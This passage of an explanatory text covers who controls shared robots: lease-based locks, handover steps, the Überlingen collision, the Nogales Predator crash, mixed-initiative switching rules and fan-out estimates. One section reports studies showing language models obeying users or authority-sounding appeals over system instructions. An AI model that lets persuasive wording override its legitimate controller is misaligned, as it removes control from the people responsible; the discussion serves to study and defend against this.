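| 0 | The manager requests control | Granted, because there is no holder | Stands in aisle six |
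| 1 | The manager orders it to the loading bay | Accepted | Starts moving |
| 2 | The supervisor orders it to stay in aisle six | Rejected; his console shows that the manager is in charge | Keeps moving |
| 3 | The manager's last signal, just before his tablet loses the radio link | Lease renewed | Keeps moving |
| 4 | The supervisor requests control | Refused, because the ranks are equal and the lease is fresh | Keeps moving |
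| 5 | Nothing | The last signal is two seconds old | Keeps moving |
| 6 | Nothing | The last signal is three seconds old, so the lease is stale | Halts |
| 7 | The supervisor requests control again | Granted | Stands still |
| 8 | The supervisor orders it back to aisle six | Accepted | Drives back |
| 9 | The tablet reconnects and resends the order to the loading bay | Rejected, because the supervisor is now the holder | Keeps driving back |
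| 10 | A firefighter presses the stop button on its casing | Accepted | Stops |
| 11 | The supervisor repeats his order | Rejected, because a stop is in force | Stands still |

Between seconds 3 and 6, the robot carries out an order from a man who can no longer change it, while the software turns away the man who could. The robot covers up to

speed × *T* = 1.5 m/s × 3 s = 4.5 m

in this time, plus its braking distance. A shorter lease would reduce the distance. But with a lease of one second, the robot would halt after almost every missed signal, and in a burning building there may be many.

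If the vendor had ranked its supervisor above the manager, the supervisor would have controlled the robot in second 4. But he would also win every other disagreement, including those about aisles where he has no camera. He could have avoided the problem by sending a stop in second 2, which the software would have accepted at once.

The algorithm determines whose orders the robot follows, but it doesn't check whether those orders are good. If a crew is waiting for aisle six to clear, the supervisor's valid order in second 8 sends the robot back into their way. He may not know why the manager moved it, because he took over a silent robot instead of receiving it in a planned transfer.

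### One source of control in the factory

Industrial robots have a stricter rule called *single point of control*, under which only one source can start the robot's motion and no other source can override it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defined the rule this way in a 2020 draft of ISO 10218-1, its safety standard for industrial robots. The finished edition (ISO, 2025) lists it among the robot's safety functions, along with others such as speed monitoring. The switch manufacturer IDEC says that Part 2, which covers complete robot installations, has a new clause on local control, remote control and single point of control.

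The rule protects, for example, a technician who is teaching a robot its movements, because she may have to stand within reach of the arm while it can move. A3's *New Thinking in Machinery Safeguarding Strategy* describes the pendant, the single point of control, as her primary safeguard. If a colleague at a desk could also start the arm, it could move when she did not expect it to and injure her.

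Even with one controller, the arm can move in ways the technician does not expect. At a *singularity*, a position where certain joints line up, a small movement of the tool can require a large and sudden movement of the joints. A3 explains that the pendant does not otherwise control this motion. The manufacturer must therefore design the robot to stop, tell the technician about the singularity and wait for a specific response before it continues.

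ÚNMS SR's *STN EN ISO 10218-1* (2025), the Slovak standards office's edition of the standard, excludes airborne robots, robots used in law enforcement and service robots to which the public has access. It also excludes the hazards that arise when a robot is mounted on a mobile platform. The standard would therefore be of little use for the police drone or for the driving of the owner's forty robots. It is voluntary, but once the European Union officially cites it, a manufacturer who follows it is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements of the Machinery Directive. The Slovak edition links the clause on single point of control to the directive's requirement for control devices.

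Factory managers can use such a strict rule because they keep the public out and know who will be working there, but at a fire, people arrive who aren't registered in the system.

### Showing who has control

A lock is more useful if everyone can see who holds it. *A Multi-Operator Mixed-Reality Interface for Multi-Robot Control and Coordination* (Adekoya, Sgorbissa and Recchiuto, 2026) describes HORUS, a system that shows this to operators through headsets, alongside a miniature map of the robots' surroundings. Each robot has its own lease. The robot appears white when it is free, green when the operator holds the lease, and red when someone else does, in which case its controls are unavailable. All operators have equal priority, and the first active user keeps the robot. An open control panel counts as active use, so an operator who opens one and then attends to something else may prevent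 a colleague from using the robot.

The researchers tested HORUS with 36 people in 18 pairs. Each pair did two ten-minute searches, one in a simulated office and one in a simulated hospital. In each search, they used three robots to find as many of ten markers as they could. In one trial, the partners stood in the same room and saw the same map in the same place. In the other, they were in separate rooms with separate maps and could not talk. The researchers varied the order of conditions and buildings between pairs.

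| Measure | Same room | Separate rooms | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markers found per pair | 3.94 | 4.22 | 0.633 |
| Overall workload | 3.38 | 3.34 | 0.935 |
| Quality of collaboration, as rated by participants | 5.29 | 4.09 | below 0.001 |
| Ease of handing over control | 4.97 | 3.94 | 0.021 |
| Clarity about who controls a robot | 5.31 | 4.72 | 0.115 |

People clearly preferred working in the same room, although they found no more markers there. Adekoya and colleagues take the similar scores as confirmation that pairs can work together from separate rooms without talking. But with only 18 pairs and scores that varied widely, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of one marker. They also credit the shared map for the better collaboration, but talking, which only pairs in the same room could do, may have helped just as much.

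We also can't tell from the experiment how much the leases helped, because both conditions used them. Adekoya and colleagues report that the leases prevented simultaneous conflicting commands, but not how often anyone tried to take an occupied robot. To measure the benefit, they would need a third condition without leases.

People who had operated robots remotely before found an average of 4.87 markers over the two trials, compared with 2.69 for the others. This bears on who should get a robot, because under the rule of equal priority, a novice who reached a robot first could keep it from a more experienced partner.

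Colours are enough when "someone else" can only be one person. With three organisations, operators need a name and some idea of what that person may do. Grubert, Dudley and colleagues (2026), in *Extended Reality as a Mediation Layer for Situated Human Control*, propose displaying the authorised operator, the scope and duration of their control, any pending approvals and the right to override. In one of their examples, an experienced worker hands one step of a task to a trainee but keeps the right to approve or interrupt it. They also want each approval to specify what it covers, such as one path or a limited period. A nurse who approves a robot lifting a patient's leg would then not have approved whatever it does next.

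This proposal is untested. Grubert and colleagues suspect that users may look at such displays at first and later ignore them, so a test would have to run longer than two ten-minute trials. It would also have to include unexpected changes of control, because a display of who is in charge adds little when everyone already knows.

### When a human order contradicts a machine's

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev and a DHL cargo Boeing collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft. Many of the Tupolev's passengers were schoolchildren. Both aircraft were flying at about 36,000 feet on crossing paths. The air traffic controller responsible for them, in Zurich, was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled the main telephone system and a visual warning on his radar display.

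The controller noticed the danger late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. A few seconds later, the collision avoidance systems on both aircraft, known as TCAS, issued orders for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The two TCAS units exchange data to coordinate their orders, but they work without the controller. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction, and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS. Both aircraft descended, and they collided less than a minute after the controller's first order.

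The aircraft would probably have been separated if both crews had followed the controller or both had followed TCAS. The controller had left the Boeing at its existing altitude, so his plan would have worked, though narrowly and late. He and TCAS were both directing the aircraft, but TCAS did not receive his orders, and he did not know what it had advised because it did not send its advice to his screen.

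The crews had no settled rule for such a conflict. German investigators later found that the international and national rules and the manufacturer's and airlines' manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual treated air traffic control as the more important protection and TCAS as an additional aid. Two Japan Airlines aircraft had already narrowly missed each other seventeen months earlier, after one crew obeyed the controller and the other obeyed TCAS.

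The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for aviation, clarified its procedures in 2003. Pilots must follow an order to climb or descend from TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, even if it contradicts the air traffic controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports such an order, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's flight path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

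This rule puts a machine above a human, but only for a manoeuvre that lasts seconds. TCAS has fresher data than the controller for that purpose, and it can coordinate with the other aircraft faster than two crews can by radio. Afterwards, the controller directs the traffic again. The rule depends on the crews obeying it, so engineers improved a later version of TCAS to recognise more reliably when one aircraft is moving the wrong way and reverse its advice to the other.

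The warehouse robots already have a rule of this kind, since they will not drive towards a person even if the supervisor orders it. But the sensors should not override orders about where the robot goes next, because they are a poor guide to that choice.

### Robots that take spoken orders

Leases work because each order reaches the software from a known device. A robot driven by a *language model*, a program trained on large amounts of text, can act on ordinary speech. Its microphone picks up the operator, a visitor and a television in the next room. Unless engineers add a separate check, all of this speech can reach the model as one stream of text.

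Grubert and colleagues describe a hospital robot that helps to lift a patient's leg and may hear a nurse, a doctor, a trainee and a relative at the bedside. It has to distinguish an authorised command from conversation, from the patient's speech, and from the nurse explaining to the trainee what the robot would do if she told it to lift. They suggest combining explicit handovers with assigned roles, voice recognition, and where people look and stand. None of these is reliable alone, but if every order required a password, the nurse might have to type while holding the patient's leg.

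Developers have tried to train language models to rank instructions by source. Usually, instructions from the company that deploys the model take priority over those from the user, and both take priority over any text the model finds while working. *IHEval* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models follow this ranking, using 3,538 examples in nine kinds of task. All the models did much worse when instructions conflicted, and the best open-source model resolved only 48 per cent of the conflicts correctly.

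Geng and colleagues (2025) found in *Control Illusion* that six leading models did not reliably prioritise system instructions over user instructions, even in simple conflicts about formatting. Appeals to authority, expertise or majority opinion influenced the models more than the separation between system and user did. A robot with this weakness might obey a passer-by who sounds like a fire chief instead of the firefighter who is actually in charge of it.

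Training can improve matters. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), OpenAI researchers reported that extra training on such conflicts raised a small GPT-5 model's average score across their tests from about 84 to 94 per cent. The 2025 results are therefore a poor guide to current models. But OpenAI tested its own method, and all three sets of tests used written instructions whose source the software had already labelled. A robot first has to work out who is speaking. If it gets the speaker right 95 per cent of the time and then ranks the orders correctly 94 per cent of the time, it handles

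0.95 × 0.94 ≈ 0.89

of the conflicts correctly, provided the two kinds of error are independent. The 95 per cent is an invented figure, but even with it, roughly one conflict in nine would go wrong. That may be acceptable for a robot that fetches towels, but it would be alarming for one that lifts patients.

A safer design uses the language model to interpret requests and ordinary software to decide whether they are permitted. If the model interprets a request as an order to send the robot to the loading bay, a separate program checks whether the speaker holds the lease before anything moves. Persuasive wording cannot change the result. The design still depends on recognising the speaker, so for risky movements the software could require confirmation on the holder's own device.

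### The right to stop and the right to direct

Strict locks are meant to prevent dangerous orders, but in an emergency they can also shut out the person who sees the danger. Suppose a firefighter in the loading bay sees robot 17 rolling towards her colleague. She can judge the immediate danger better than anyone at a console, but she has no account, lease or rank in the fleet software.

The best reply is that she needs the right to stop the robot, which can be given to many more people than the right to direct it. Orders to stop don't conflict with each other, as orders to go to different places do. Someone who presses stop also doesn't need to know the robot's task or what is around the next corner. If she stops it by mistake, the result is usually a delay, but a wrong order to move can injure someone she can't see. ISO's draft definition allows for this difference, because it gives one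 source the exclusive right to start motion but not the exclusive right to stop it.

The reply is weaker where standing still is dangerous. A robot that stops in a doorway can trap a crew, and a drone that stops moving forward still uses its battery to stay in the air. It also matters how many machines the button stops. ISO's draft says that an emergency stop may halt one machine or everything, and calls the part that a safety device controls its "span-of-control", which is unrelated to the management term for how many subordinates a manager has. If the button on robot 17 stopped all forty robots, the firefighter could save her colleague but block several escape routes.

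A stop command that anyone can use can also be triggered by mistake or misused. A visitor can repeatedly halt a delivery robot for fun, and a robot that listens for the word "stop" may react when people nearby mention a bus stop. After enough of these interruptions, owners will be tempted to restrict the command. It would be better to let the holder restart the robot quickly after a false stop, once someone has checked the area, than to make real stops difficult.

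If a robot can safely stand still, letting anyone stop it answers most of the objection to strict locks. Other robots need a different simple command that people nearby can use, such as one that sends the robot to a refuge the owner chose in advance, or one that releases its wheels so that two firefighters can push it aside. One holder can keep full control, but the owner also needs to decide in advance how police officers and firefighters can get it when these commands aren't enough.

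## Handing control from one controller to another

A *handover* is the transfer of control or command between people, control stations, or a person and a machine. It has to pass on both the right to give orders and the knowledge needed to give good ones. Software can transfer the right almost instantly, but the knowledge takes longer. When the night manager's tablet lost its radio link, for example, the vendor's supervisor gained control of robot 17 within a few seconds, but nobody told him why the manager had sent it to the loading bay.

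### The steps of a handover

Suppose the tablet still works and the manager wants to hand control of robot 17 to the supervisor while the robot stands in aisle six. A complete handover has seven steps.

| Step | What the two men and the software do | What can happen if they skip it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The manager asks the supervisor to take robot 17 | The supervisor takes the wrong robot, or takes this one in the middle of a manoeuvre |
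| Check of the receiver | The manager asks whether the supervisor has a camera view and time to spare, and tells him that a crew needs the aisle | The supervisor gets a robot he can't see, or sends it into the crew's way |
| Matching of settings | The supervisor sets his console to the robot's current destination and speed limit | The robot changes speed or direction at the moment of the switch, although nobody meant it to |
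| Acceptance | The supervisor says that he is taking robot 17 | The manager stops watching while the supervisor is still busy with another robot |
| Switch | The software makes the supervisor the holder and rejects the manager's later orders | Both men think that the supervisor has control, but the robot still follows the tablet |
| Confirmation | Both screens show the new holder, and the supervisor tries a small, harmless command | A failed switch goes unnoticed until the first urgent order |
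| Record | The software logs the time, both names, the settings and any unfinished task | Investigators can't tell who had control, and the next shift doesn't know what is unfinished |

The manager should stay responsible for the robot until the confirmation arrives. If the handover breaks off before the switch, the manager still has control, and he and the supervisor both know it. Whoever starts the handover needs change authority, but the supervisor must still accept the robot, because he cannot look after one assigned to him while he is on the telephone.

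Emergencies leave less time for a handover. If the manager has collapsed, he can't brief anyone, so the software should show the supervisor the robot's last order and current settings. The supervisor can shorten the briefing, but he should be much more reluctant to skip matching the settings, which takes seconds and prevents the robot from doing something unexpected.

### The Predator crash near Nogales

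On 25 April 2006, a Predator B, an uncrewed aircraft with a 66-foot wingspan, crashed near Nogales, Arizona, while patrolling the border for US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). It came down within 100 yards of a house but injured nobody. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the flight in its *Brief of Accident* (2007).

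General Atomics, the manufacturer, also flew and maintained the aircraft under contract. The company's pilot sat at one of two nearly identical consoles, and a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the other. Each console had a *condition lever*, whose function depended on whether that console was controlling the aircraft. If it was, the lever's forward position kept the fuel valve open, and the middle position closed it, which stopped the engine. On the camera console, the lever adjusted the iris of the lens. Operators usually left it in the middle position, which locked the iris.

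The pilot took over from a colleague at three in the morning after a normal briefing. About half an hour later, his console froze. He decided to fly from the camera console and told the agent sitting there, who left the seat and then the control station. The checklist for switching consoles had five items. Without consulting it, the pilot checked two of them, the ignition and the stability system. He skipped the other three, which were to match the levers on the new console to those on the old one, because he was in a hurry, he later told investigators. When he switched control at 3:32:57, the condition lever on the camera console was still in the middle position, which cut off the engine's fuel.

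Four seconds later, an engine warning appeared on a lower display. The station used the same alarm tone for every fault, and a technician heard it and thought they had lost the satellite link. The pilot could see that the aircraft was losing height but not why, and he thought the second console had frozen too. He and the technician switched off the ground transmitter so that the aircraft would begin its automatic lost-link routine. Without an engine, the aircraft sank below the transmitter's line of sight. The pilot's former instructor, whom he had telephoned, then arrived and saw that the levers were in the wrong positions, but nobody could contact the aircraft any more.

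In its letter to CBP, *Safety Recommendation* (2007), the NTSB concluded that the second console had been working. The pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had recognised the failure quickly, but the main display at the camera console wasn't showing engine data, which camera operators don't normally use. He had skipped the matching and also lacked a good way to confirm the handover.

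The checklist also called for pilots in both seats, ready to switch control back. CBP's procedures assigned the second seat to the technician, who was to help with the checklist. He was in the station that night but did not take on this role, and he later unplugged the first console's processor.

The supervision was just as weak. The pilot had 519 hours on the older Predator A, which has no condition lever, but only 27 on the Predator B. According to his training record, he had not completed the ground or air modules on handover procedures. A CBP employee who was himself still in training had verbally approved him on condition that an instructor was present in the control station, but the instructor was in a hangar across the tarmac.

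The NTSB named the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the instructor's absence as the probable cause. It listed the repeated console failures, the manufacturer's poor maintenance and CBP's inadequate oversight as contributing factors. According to a log, the consoles had frozen 16 times since December 2005, including twice just before this flight. The technician had responded to those two freezes by swapping processor cards between the consoles, which may have moved an unsolved fault to the backup.

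The console made the pilot's error easy to make. In July 2004, the crew of a closely related Coast Guard aircraft had also accidentally cut off the fuel while switching positions, but they restarted the engine. After the Nogales crash, someone proposed a software lock that would block a transfer while the levers were in different positions. The NTSB could not evaluate the proposal because CBP and General Atomics had not released the details.

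Such a lock would have prevented this switch, but it could also delay an urgent transfer from a broken console. Alternatively, the system could keep the aircraft's current fuel setting after the switch and ignore the new lever until the pilot has moved it to match. This would protect a pilot in a hurry without delaying the transfer.

The chain of command was fairly clear when control was switched. The pilot was flying, the agent gave up his seat when asked, and no one gave a conflicting order. A clearer rule about whose orders to follow would not have changed the lever's position.

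### When the machine gives control back

A driver with an assisted-driving system can go through several handovers in one journey, often with no briefing. In *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), an interview study of such drivers, one driver found handovers predictable because he thought that his car disengaged only when it lacked suitable input. Another feared that the system could return control on a bend while the driver wasn't paying attention. Drivers can also take control by accident, for example by flinching and gripping the wheel.

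These interviews show why acceptance matters, though not how often such handovers go wrong. The software may register a hand on the wheel as a takeover even if the driver has only been startled, and a car that disengages has completed the switch whether or not the driver has looked up. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about escalation in general, which is useless if the person who receives the problem lacks the context, time or expertise to deal with it.

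### HierEMICS and the struggle for control

In a *mixed-initiative* system, either the human or the software may take control, which can lead to a struggle over it. For example, an operator slows the robot down to look at something, the software treats the slow progress as bad driving and takes over, and the operator takes the robot back.

*A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues, 2022) describes HierEMICS, a system meant to reduce these struggles. Its predecessor, EMICS, compared the robot's speed with the speed a route planner would choose, and could switch control when the difference was large. HierEMICS also estimates whether the operator is looking at the screen, based on their head position in a webcam image, and whether they are exploring a place of interest, based on the robot's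 path.

The software then goes through seven ranked rules and follows the first that applies. If the operator is looking away while the robot drives itself, the software keeps control. If the operator is looking away while steering a moving robot, the software takes over. An operator who is watching and exploring keeps control even if the robot is making slow progress. The software considers the speed difference only after these checks. The first rule automates the check that the person receiving control can take over, though a person can face a screen while thinking about something else.

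Thirteen people drove a simulated robot through a disaster site twice, once with each system. The researchers also gave them puzzles about rotated shapes to distract them.

| Average per trial | EMICS | HierEMICS |
|---|---|---|
| Struggles for control, noted by experimenters | 9.92 | 4.77 |
| Struggles for control, reported by participants | 9.00 | 3.85 |
| All switches of control | 28.15 | 16.38 |
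| Switches started by the software | 11.62 | 5.54 |
| Collisions | 1.23 | 0.23 |
| Completion time | 283 s | 272 s |
| Workload score | 43.66 | 40.00 |

The differences in time and workload were not statistically significant. The paper gives a p-value of 0.23 for collisions, but this is probably a misprint, because the test statistic corresponds to about 0.023, which would be significant. People also made fewer switches (about 10.8 instead of 16.5, after subtracting the software's switches from the total), presumably because they had less reason to take the robot back.

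Panagopoulos and colleagues attribute the drop in collisions to the drop in struggles, which participants also blamed for collisions. This is plausible because an operator in a narrow passage can't steer well while the software keeps interrupting. But the experiment had no condition in which only the human could switch control, so although it shows that a better-informed machine interrupts less, it doesn't show whether the machine should have been allowed to take control at all. They cite an alternative from Owan and colleagues, in which a transfer is completed only if the side that didn't propose it consents.

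### A rule based on costs

HierEMICS relies on experts to rank its rules. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, instead calculate whether a switch is worth its cost. Cost here is a single score that combines how far the robot is from where it should be, the effort of controlling it, and the burden of switching. The rule uses five quantities:

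- *V*<sub>H</sub> is the expected future cost if the human has control from the next moment on.
- *V*<sub>A</sub> is the same cost if the autonomous software has control.
- *h* is what it costs the human to switch, including mental effort and the risk of the transition.
- *a* is the software's switching cost.
- *p* is the probability of a human override, meaning that the human takes control without a request from the software.

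The cost gap is *D* = *V*<sub>A</sub> − *V*<sub>H</sub>, so a positive *D* means that the human would do better. While the human has control, the two sides hand over to the software only if

*D* + *h* + *a* ≤ 0

The software must therefore be better by at least the sum of both switching costs, and both sides have to take part. While the software has control, there are three sensible options. Measured from *V*<sub>H</sub>, they cost:

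- software keeps control: *D*
- human tries to override: (1 − *p*)*D* + *h*
- agreed handover to the human: *h* + *a*

The human incurs *h* even if the attempt fails. Overriding is at least as good as leaving the software in control when *D* ≥ *h*/*p*, and an agreed handover is better than overriding when *D* > *a*/(1 − *p*).

The human can take control without the software's acceptance, but any other handover requires both to accept it. If the software requests a handover and the human does nothing, the software keeps control. This prevents the situation the driver on the bend feared, in which control passes to someone who is looking elsewhere.

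Now let *h* = 2 and *a* = 3. With *p* = 0.5, the human should override when the gap is between 2/0.5 = 4 and 3/0.5 = 6, and the two should agree on a handover when it is above 6. With *p* = 0.8, the human should override when the gap is between 2/0.8 = 2.5 and 3/0.2 = 15. The table compares three gaps.

| Gap *D* | Software keeps control | Override, *p* = 0.5 | Override, *p* = 0.8 | Agreed handover | Cheapest if *p* = 0.5 | Cheapest if *p* = 0.8 |
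|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 5 | Software keeps control | Override |
| 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 3 | 5 | Override | Override |
| 8 | 8 | 6 | 3.6 | 5 | Agreed handover | Override |

A more reliable override is thus worth using for a smaller advantage. If *p* is below *h*/(*h* + *a*), here 0.4, overriding never gives the lowest loss. The published rule goes wrong in this range because it doesn't compare leaving the software in control with an agreed handover. With *p* = 0.3, Banik and Hovakimyan's rule would leave the software in control until the gap reached 2/0.3 ≈ 6.7. But at a gap of 6, leaving it in control gives a loss of 6, while an agreed handover gives a loss of 5.

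Banik and Hovakimyan describe *p* as the likelihood that the human exercises the right to override, and they propose to estimate it by counting how often people do so. The formula, however, applies *p* after the human has already decided to act. Their companion paper, *Flip-Team* (2026), defines *p* as the chance that an attempt to override succeeds, which fits the formula better. If a supervisor rarely intervenes but his override button always works, counting his interventions would give a low *p*, and the rule would treat the button as unreliable.

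Banik and Hovakimyan tested the rule on a simulated drone that had to descend to a set height. They averaged the results over 1,000 random starting states.

| Strategy | Total cost | Average switches | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| New switching rule | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |
| Human always in control | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Software always in control | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Switch whenever the error crosses a fixed limit | 55.3 | 0.92 | 41% |

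The new rule's cost was about 6 per cent lower than that of constant human control and 11 per cent lower than that of constant software control. The paper's conclusion gives these reductions as 35 and 47 per cent, which contradicts its table. The paper also describes the human overriding early in the descent, when *p* was 0.3, although its threshold for this test rules out overriding when *p* is below 0.6.

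The "human" was another control program, and the researchers chose its override probabilities by hand. Each descent lasted 30 steps of a tenth of a second, so the 1.8 switches took place within three seconds. A real supervisor might need that long to find the right window. The comparison with the fixed limit is still useful, because that strategy switched only half as often as the new rule and yet did worst, which shows that the timing of switches matters as well as their number.

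The rule also assumes that both sides are trying to reduce the same cost. This is reasonable for a pilot and an autopilot, but the warehouse's owner and the vendor may disagree about how much a damaged robot matters compared with damaged stock. *Flip Co-op* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2025), an earlier version, includes an extension for differing aims, but someone would still have to quantify the disagreement.

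### When nobody has control

If the radio link fails, the operator can no longer steer the robot, and it has to follow instructions it received earlier. A ground robot may stop, and a drone may hover, land or fly home. The people in charge keep their command and responsibility, but nobody outside the robot has control for the moment.

The Predator's lost-link routine was more elaborate. According to the NTSB's accident brief, the aircraft would normally turn to a preset heading and climb at full power if it was too low. It would then fly to a point 2.5 nautical miles away and follow a stored route until the crew restored the link. If they never did, it couldn't land, so it would circle until it ran out of fuel and crash somewhere along the route.

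Before crews can rely on a fallback, they have to check it as they would check a person taking over control. When the crew of the aircraft near Nogales switched off the transmitter, they effectively handed control to a stored program that needed a running engine. To save battery power, the aircraft shut down its satellite link, which its automatic ignition needed to work. The program was therefore less able to rescue the aircraft than the pilot at his second console, who could have moved the lever.

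The stored instructions were also out of date. The aircraft was supposed to fly at 15,000 feet, but the pilot who set up the mission had entered an initial lost-link altitude of 9,000 feet. Even with a working engine, this could have taken the aircraft out of its reserved airspace and made it harder to restore the link. CBP had changed the lost-link routes without telling air traffic controllers, who expected the aircraft to follow the course they knew from earlier incidents. The NTSB recommended routes that put fewer people at risk, a safe place to crash as a last resort, and a way to restart the engine without the ground link.

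A fallback that suits one place can also be wrong in another. A robot that stops in a doorway may block it, so the owner could store a different instruction for each area. For example, the robot could stop in an aisle but move out of a doorway before stopping, though smoke may prevent it from moving safely.

*Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) describes a more flexible approach for ships, in which a model that interprets images and text chooses a fallback path from several drawn on a camera image. The researchers tested it at sea with a diver's flag, a hazard that a system has to understand as well as detect. They also studied how operators supervised the ship between the alarm and their override, but with a sample of only five. Choosing a path on the spot avoids outdated instructions but makes the fallback harder for others nearby to predict.

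Once the link returns, the robot should not automatically resume its last order, because the reason for that order may no longer apply. Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) sorted 361 requirements from 14 sources in *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, and they give authorising restarts after failures as an example of human control. For robot 17, this would mean a new handover, with someone checking the bay before the robot moves again.

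### How often to hand over

The case for frequent handovers is that different controllers are good at different things. The supervisor may be best at freeing a robot that has jammed, the software at driving it down an empty aisle, and the night manager at getting it past a fallen rack that only he can see. If one of them stays in control throughout, some of these tasks will go to a controller that is worse at them.

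The trouble is that each handover interrupts what people know about the robot. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality display for drone fleets, ranks control transitions among the most mentally demanding events in supervision. Operators who have been less involved may respond too late, and they may also be wrong about which mode the robot is in and therefore about what it will do. A chain of short briefings can make this worse. If each briefing passed on nine tenths of what the previous holder knew, and nobody looked for more, then after four handovers

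0.9<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.66

or about two thirds would remain. The nine tenths is an invented figure, and a good log could restore much of the loss, but only if the new holder has time to read it.

Banik and Hovakimyan's rule can be used to weigh the benefit of a handover against its cost. With *h* = 2 and *a* = 3, an agreed handover to the human and another back to the software cost 5 each, for a total of 10. If human control saves half a unit of cost per second, the human has to keep the robot for at least 20 seconds to recover that cost. The rule also discourages switching back and forth. With *p* = 0.8, whoever has control keeps it as long as the gap is between −5 and 2.5, so small changes in performance don't trigger a handover.

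The drawbacks of switching control are easier to describe than to measure, and frequent switching is harder to justify when people have to reassess the scene each time. The best evidence from real operators is the HierEMICS test, in which fewer switches were associated with fewer collisions and the work took no longer. The test involved one robot and one person, so it probably understates the difficulty of passing a robot between organisations.

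Long missions make some handovers unavoidable. The Predator typically flew for 14 hours, and its pilots had to relieve one another every couple of hours. A team that rarely transfers control will also do it badly in an emergency, as the Nogales pilot did. It makes sense to practise handovers often but, during real work, to make them only when they bring a clear advantage and, where possible, while the robot is standing still. The vendor's supervisor has another reason to limit them, because each time he takes over one robot, he has less attention for the other thirty-nine.

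## How many robots one person can direct, and how teams share them

An operator can help other robots while one works alone for ten minutes, but not if it needs steering every few seconds. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* uses the time a robot can work alone to estimate *fan-out*, the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once.

### The fan-out estimate

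The estimate needs two quantities. *Neglect time* (*NT*) is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention. *Interaction time* (*IT*) is how long the operator needs to get it going again. Each robot therefore takes up *IT* out of every *NT* + *IT* seconds of the operator's time, and fan-out is the number of robots that fit into that period:

fan-out = (*NT* + *IT*)/*IT* = *NT*/*IT* + 1

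If a robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, one person can direct 60/15 + 1 = 5 robots. Attending to all five takes 75 seconds, which is when the first one needs help again. For the vendor's supervisor to look after forty robots at 15 seconds each, every robot would have to work alone for 39 × 15 = 585 seconds, or almost ten minutes, which is quite possible on a quiet night in the warehouse.

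Both quantities depend on more than the robot. Olsen and Goodrich found that people who distrust a robot step in sooner, which shortens its neglect time. Slowing a robot down can also lengthen its neglect time, which raises the fan-out even though less work gets done.

Interaction time includes choosing a robot, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and expressing the plan as a command. Olsen and Goodrich think understanding the situation probably limits fan-out most, however capable the robots are. This step also takes longer when the operator has more robots to keep in mind. Software can choose the next robot for the operator, but if it always picks the one making the least progress, it will keep presenting a robot that the operator should abandon, such as one with a broken wheel.

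Olsen and Wood later described how to measure these quantities in *Fan-out*. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that their users got little benefit from having more than about eight simulated robots in a search task, and that Olsen and Wood suspected the limit depended heavily on the task. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work that put the limit at eight to twelve robots.

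### When robots have to wait

The formula works exactly only if each robot needs help just as the operator finishes with the previous one. If two robots need help together, one has to wait. Cummings and Mitchell, who studied operators supervising several drones, therefore added a waiting time, *WT*:

fan-out = *NT*/(*IT* + *WT*) + 1

With 15 seconds of waiting, the estimate falls from five robots to 60/(15 + 15) + 1 = 3. The waiting time includes time spent in the queue and any delay before the operator notices that a robot needs help.

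Each robot now works for 60 seconds and is out of action for 30, so with three robots, one on average is out of action at any moment. The formula sets the limit there, but the operator could handle more than three, because a robot waiting in the queue doesn't take up the operator's time. The limit is better understood as a standard for acceptable delay.

The formula is meant to give the number of robots, but it uses the waiting time, which depends on that number. A standard queueing model avoids this circularity. The table assumes that times vary randomly, following exponential distributions with averages of 60 and 15 seconds, and that one operator answers calls in order.

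| Robots | Average wait per call | Robots working at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 s | 2.2 |
| 4 | 12 s | 2.8 |
| 5 | 19 s | 3.2 |
| 10 | 76 s | 4.0 |

The last five robots together raise the average number working by less than one. The operator can restart only one robot every 15 seconds on average, so no more than four can be working on average, however many the owner buys. This is one way a limit like the one Olsen and Wood measured can arise.

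Even this model assumes that the robots call for help independently. If smoke blinds all five at once, the last one waits 60 seconds. If it blinds all forty of the vendor's robots, the last one waits 585 seconds, or about the ten minutes each robot was supposed to manage alone. The formula also treats every second of waiting alike, although a stopped robot does more harm in a doorway than in an empty aisle. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, add that the formula ignores false alarms, which take up attention when the robot needs no help.

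Designers still use the estimate as a starting point. *FleetScape*, a drone study, estimated that each drone would need an interaction every 263 seconds on average. Taking manual control of a drone took about 38 seconds, including 5 to understand its situation. If every interaction took that long, one pilot could handle 263/38 ≈ 7 drones, and quicker interactions would raise the number. The study tested fleets of 5, 10 and 15.

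*Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates the operator's workload for robots that learn to handle objects and need a person only when they get stuck. One robot needed 21 seconds of help in 2,472 seconds of practice with a disk, and 42 seconds in 1,365 with a test tube. Ten such robots would occupy an operator for 8.5 per cent of the time with the disk and 30.8 per cent with the test tube. These are projections from one robot, and the paper warns that the averages do not limit how many robots might need help at once or how long they might wait. This matters less for a robot practising with a test tube, which can wait safely, than for a vehicle in traffic.

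### Fixed robots or a shared pool

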